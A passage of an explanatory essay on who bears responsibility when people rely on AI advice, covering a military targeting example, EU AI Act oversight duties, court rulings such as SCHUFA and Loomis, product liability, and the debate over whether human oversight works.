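| Analyst who notices that the building has changed | Knows that the file is wrong | Years | Can record the change but not correct the target list |
| Manager of the target files | Knows how old the file is | Years | Can order a check or suspend the entry |
| Supplier of the targeting software | Knows what the software does not check | Years | Can add warnings but not correct the file |
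| Planner who receives the software's recommendation | Knows what the screen shows | Minutes | Can ask for a check |
| Senior officer who sees a warning about the file's age | Knows that it may be wrong | Hours | Can remove the target |
| Commander who sets the number of targets | Knows how many files staff can check | Weeks | Can reduce the number or delay the attack |

The senior officer has enough of all three to deserve blame if she approves the target without a check, unless she has a good reason for not waiting. The commander is responsible for knowingly ordering more strikes than his staff can check, even though he may know nothing about the school. The planner is the most likely crumple zone, because her name is on the recommendation and she had only minutes. She would deserve more blame if she had ignored a current image of the school on her screen.

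Matthias's argument hardly applies, since anyone can predict that an old file may be out of date. The problem of many hands is more serious. If no warning reached the senior officer, the analyst had the knowledge while others had the power to act on it. An inquiry should ask who was responsible for passing such information on. If the army had never given anyone that job, blaming the planner would not fix the cause, and the people who designed the process would bear more of the responsibility.

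The army could better meet the tracking condition by automatically suspending old entries on the target list until someone had checked them, so that the list responded to changes on the ground. It could meet the tracing condition by naming one officer who must confirm that each file is current. She would need recent images, enough time to look at them and the authority to remove a target, because otherwise her signature would only make it easier to blame her.

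Königs's dilemma suggests that somebody listed in the table probably took an unreasonable risk, so there isn't necessarily a gap in culpability. But the public may still be unable to find out who. If the army keeps its computer logs and any inquiry findings secret, the families of the dead cannot tell whether an officer ignored a warning or never received one.

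## European law on human oversight

European law is meant to settle some of these questions before anyone is harmed. The AI Act of 2024 specifies who must be able to understand and stop a high-risk system. Data protection law gives people rights against decisions that a machine has in effect made alone, and product liability law defines when a manufacturer has to pay for an injury.

### What the provider must build

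The EU AI Act calls an organisation that develops an AI system a provider and one that uses it a deployer. It classes two groups of systems as high-risk. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including credit scoring, hiring and police work.

*Article 14*, the European Commission's online copy of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, has five paragraphs. The first requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the second, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The third requires the provider to build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to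 carry out, or do both.

The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do. Earlier cases and experiments suggest that each of these abilities can fail in practice.

| The overseer must be able to | What can get in the way |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Nobody has measured how often it fails on local cases |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Awareness does not guarantee checking |
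| Interpret the output correctly | A 93% similarity score looks like a 93% chance of guilt |
| Decide not to use the system, or override it | A quota leaves no time to look for reasons |
| Interrupt the system safely | The alert comes 0.2 seconds before the crash |

The provider must make these things possible "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 does not require anyone to measure whether overseers do them, or whether decisions improve when they do. The reviewer in the 1,000-case example could have had every ability on the list and still made the machine's answers less accurate.

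### Automation bias as a legal term

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. Article 14 mentions it particularly for systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. But the duty is weak, because the provider only has to enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency. A warning in the manual might be enough, yet even a 20-hour course did not stop flawed advice from lowering the scores of the doctors in Pakistan.

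*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider controls the interface but not how many cases the deployer assigns to each employee. The analysis also predicts that the duty will be difficult to enforce. A regulator can check that a warning exists, but can hardly check whether an overseer still has it in mind on her fiftieth case of the day.

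People may also become less vigilant as they use AI. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which people relied increasingly on systems that gave direct answers. When such a system later went wrong, they were less able to spot even obvious errors. He recommends testing whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure, which would show more than their training records.

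A more general duty to train staff has applied since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that staff understood AI well enough. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now requires them only to "support the development" of that understanding, and they need not guarantee any particular level.

### Two people for a biometric match

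The last paragraph of Article 14 covers remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database for a face caught on camera. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. However, the organisations most likely to detain someone over a false match may be exempt, because EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate for police, border and asylum authorities.

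The European Commission's *Article 26*, the Act's list of deployers' duties, sets other rules for police. Officers who search recorded images for a particular suspect need authorisation from a court or similar authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need it when they are first trying to work out who a possible suspect is, as long as they rely on objective facts that can be checked and that relate directly to the crime. That exception might well have covered the search that led Detroit police to Robert Williams, since they had video of the theft but did not know the thief's name.

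Police must also record every use in the case file, which would make it harder to conceal a match from a court, as the detective in Kentucky allegedly did. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely" on the match. The word "solely" leaves a gap, because an officer could also rely on a line-up in which the witness picks the same lookalike.

### What deployers must do

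Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A planner who had to approve targets without being able to reject any would lack that authority, if the Act applied to her. But the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no minimum time per case. A regulator could argue that "support" includes enough time to check. Until a court or official guidance confirms this, a hospital could appoint a qualified overseer and then give her more scans than she can examine.

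Deployers must monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents. Those who use an Annex III system to make or support decisions about people must tell those people. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short, since mistakes such as wrongful arrests can take years to come to light.

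### When the rules start, and whom they leave out

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26 for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for systems intended for public authorities that were on the market before those dates | 2 August 2030 |

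Private organisations may never have to make an older high-risk system comply with the Act, which covers systems that were on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that one lawfully sold unit exempts later units of the same type and model. A company could therefore start selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the unchanged design for years.

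For Annex I products, the Commission can also limit requirements, including those on oversight, where sector rules give equal or better protection. It has until August 2027 to specify these cases, so the exact duties for a mammography tool are still uncertain.

The Act does not cover military targeting. *Article 2*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes systems that public or private organisations supply or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". According to the Act's explanation in *Recital 24*, also reproduced by the firm, international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. If a European army bought a system like Maven for targeting, neither the army nor the system's supplier would have duties under Article 14.

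The word "exclusively" narrows the AI Act's national security exclusion, since police might use the same software as an intelligence service. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. An agency that uses facial recognition to prevent a terrorist attack could plausibly claim either purpose, but only national security would exempt it from the Act.

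### The SCHUFA judgment

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on whether a company can avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the final decision to someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how the score worked, SCHUFA described its method only in outline, calling the details a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

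Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency's production of a credit score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with a low score.

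The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the lender generally would not have known how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court looked at the score's influence on the decision, so a nominal sign-off is a poor way to avoid the law. An employee who signs whatever the score suggests does not reduce that influence. Once Article 22 applies, the decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

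The remedy for an automated decision is thus another human reviewer, who might also defer to the score. But the reviewer has an advantage over the clerk who signed the refusal, because she starts from the applicant's objection. If the applicant can show that a recorded debt belonged to someone else with the same name, the reviewer has something to check the score against.

It is hard to establish how strongly a lender draws on a score. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff may be following the score without opening the files, or they may be reading every file and finding the same problems the software found. To tell which, a court would need to know what staff decide when they cannot see the score. Spatola cites an argument by Ruschemeier and Hondrich that the legal line between automated and human decisions is too simple, because automation bias can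 distort a process that people formally control.

### What later rulings and Article 86 add

Later in December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the SCHUFA test to a program that the public employment service ran to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. The service's advisers had the final say, but the court did not treat that as decisive and sent the case back for findings on how far the estimate determined what they did. The ruling brought the test closer to ordinary decision support, where one organisation both runs the software and employs the person who decides.

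In February 2025 the EU Court clarified what explanation people can demand of an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It might be enough to say how different data would have changed the result. For example, an agency could tell an applicant that they would have passed with an income 300 euros a month higher. Lumbroso wants AI agents to record statements of this kind, which the applicant can test. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

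The AI Act also gives people the right to ask a deployer to explain the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements (European Commission, *Article 86*). The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumers' organisation BEUC, argues that people refused credit, insurance or a job cannot challenge the decision without this information.

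AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that the new right in Article 86 may have little practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar one. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not give the same right. But it covers decisions made "on the basis of" an AI's output and omits the GDPR's word "solely". It could therefore help someone whose case a human really did consider with a machine's advice, which Article 22 of the GDPR would not cover. Article 86 covers only Annex III systems, though, so a patient harmed by a medical device under Annex I would not normally have the right.

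Article 86's starting date is also open to dispute. The Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave it as 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not postpone the article itself. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so a deployer could argue that until December 2027 there is no high-risk system to explain.

### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

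The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a more permissive view of advisory scores in State v. Loomis (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from police and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The scores rated Loomis as high risk, and he received six years in prison. He argued that he could not challenge the scores because the company kept its method secret, and that the scores reflected group statistics and took account of his sex.

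The court upheld the sentence. Judges could consider a COMPAS score but could not use it to determine whether someone went to prison or for how long, and they had to give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing scores also had to carry written warnings, including that the method was secret, that the scores described groups, and that some studies had raised concerns about whether the program rated minority offenders too highly.

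Both courts considered how much the score had influenced the outcome, but they relied on different evidence. In Loomis, the Wisconsin court accepted the trial judge's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may have been right, but a judge who has seen a score cannot easily know what he would have done without it, and the pathologists who saw an AI's prediction moved nearly halfway towards it. The court in SCHUFA relied on a pattern of refusals across many applicants, which does not depend on anyone's account of their own reasoning.

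The warnings resemble the AI Act's duty on automation bias, since both rely on people to correct for a problem once they know about it. A judge who reads that a score may be biased still does not know how large the bias is or which way to adjust for it in a given case. Loomis never found out how the program had weighted his answers. Under the reasoning in Dun & Bradstreet, a European loan applicant could get a fuller explanation of a refusal than Loomis got of a score used at his sentencing. The comparison is imperfect because different EU rules govern personal data in criminal cases.

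### Who pays for the harm

The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

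Proving a defect could be hard for a woman whose cancer a radiologist missed because the AI had not marked it. Every such tool misses some cancers, so one miss does not prove a defect. She would have to show that the software was less safe than people were entitled to expect. The directive helps by letting courts order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely.

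The radiologist's mistake would not reduce what the manufacturer owed the patient, because the directive keeps a manufacturer fully liable to the victim even when a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage. National law may let the manufacturer recover some of the money from that party. Full liability works against the moral crumple zone, at least financially. Courts also consider how people can be expected to use a product, so a patient could argue that a tool is defective if it is safe only when doctors never over-rely on it. Since Article 14 names automation bias, a supplier would struggle to call it unforeseeable.

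The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a refused loan or a night in police custody. Someone harmed in those ways would need another basis for a claim, such as the GDPR's right to compensation for unlawful data processing.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. The directive would have made it easier to sue people at fault, for example by letting courts presume that the fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

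The loss is smaller for decision support, because the proposal's introductory text said it need not cover cases in which an AI only gave advice and a person then made the harmful decision. The Commission reasoned that the damage could then be traced to that person as easily as if no AI had been involved. That reasoning is doubtful, because a patient may know which doctor misread her scan and still be unable to show whether the doctor was careless or the software had given the doctor bad advice.

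### Green's case against oversight rules

The American researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in a 2022 article. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some required that staff keep their discretion, and others required that human involvement be meaningful. He argued that all of them depend on the assumption that people can reliably judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes, and that the evidence contradicts this.

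His main objection was that such rules can do harm even though they look like a minimum precaution. If legislators believe a person will catch the errors, they may approve a system they would otherwise have rejected as too inaccurate or unfair. On his view, the rules also protect the agency more than the people affected by its decisions. When the system fails, the agency that chose it and the company that sold it can blame the front-line employee who was supposed to intervene, such as a caseworker who signed off on cutting someone's benefits.

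Green proposed institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review that case, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency from critics, who now have to show that oversight has failed.

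An experiment by the Commission's Joint Research Centre supports his doubts. In 2025 Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues reported on 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. Some received recommendations from an AI that discriminated, others from one designed to be fair. The two groups followed the recommendations equally often, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions, but participants' own prejudices still affected the results. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness.

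The experiment tested oversight by people who decide individual cases, and they had no clear guidance on when to override the AI. Its findings give little reason to rely on this case-by-case oversight, but they are weaker evidence about auditors who study a system's results as a whole.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of human oversight can accept most of this evidence. Gaube and colleagues agree that oversight fails easily. They define it as a deliberate task with trained staff and explicit responsibilities, and judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces harm. They distinguish three goals, from least to most demanding. The first is for a person to take over when a system fails or reaches its limits, the second is to detect individual errors, and the third is to make the person and the machine together more accurate than either alone. Most of the discouraging experiments concern the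 second and third. A hospital could still need someone who can switch to manual reading when the software breaks down.

They also want compliance officers to watch for breaches of law and to be able to order changes, such as retraining a model. The legal scholar Johann Laux made a related argument in 2023. Overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, so he proposed designing institutions to guard against this, for example by requiring overseers to justify decisions, limiting their terms and having them decide in groups.

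Another defence of Article 14 is that it is only one of several requirements. Providers must also manage risks, test their systems and meet standards of accuracy, so the law does not require the overseer to fix a bad system. This answers part of Green's argument, but legislators could still tolerate larger remaining risks because they expect the overseer to deal with them. Experiments on individual reviewers cannot show whether legislators do this, because it depends on how governments approve systems.

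His proposal has drawbacks too. If an agency must prove that oversight works before it can use a tool, people may have to live with worse decisions in the meantime. In the Swedish trial, screening detected a smaller share of the cancers among women in the control group than among those whose radiologists had AI. Agencies seldom have to meet the same standard of proof for their present methods, which may rely on tired staff and offer no second opinion.

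A basic version of that test does not have to take long. An agency could plant known errors in the system's output, and an army could do the same in an exercise. If staff caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the agency could be fairly confident that they would catch between 50% and 70% of such errors overall. Article 14 does not prevent a regulator or a cautious buyer from asking for these results before the rules take effect.
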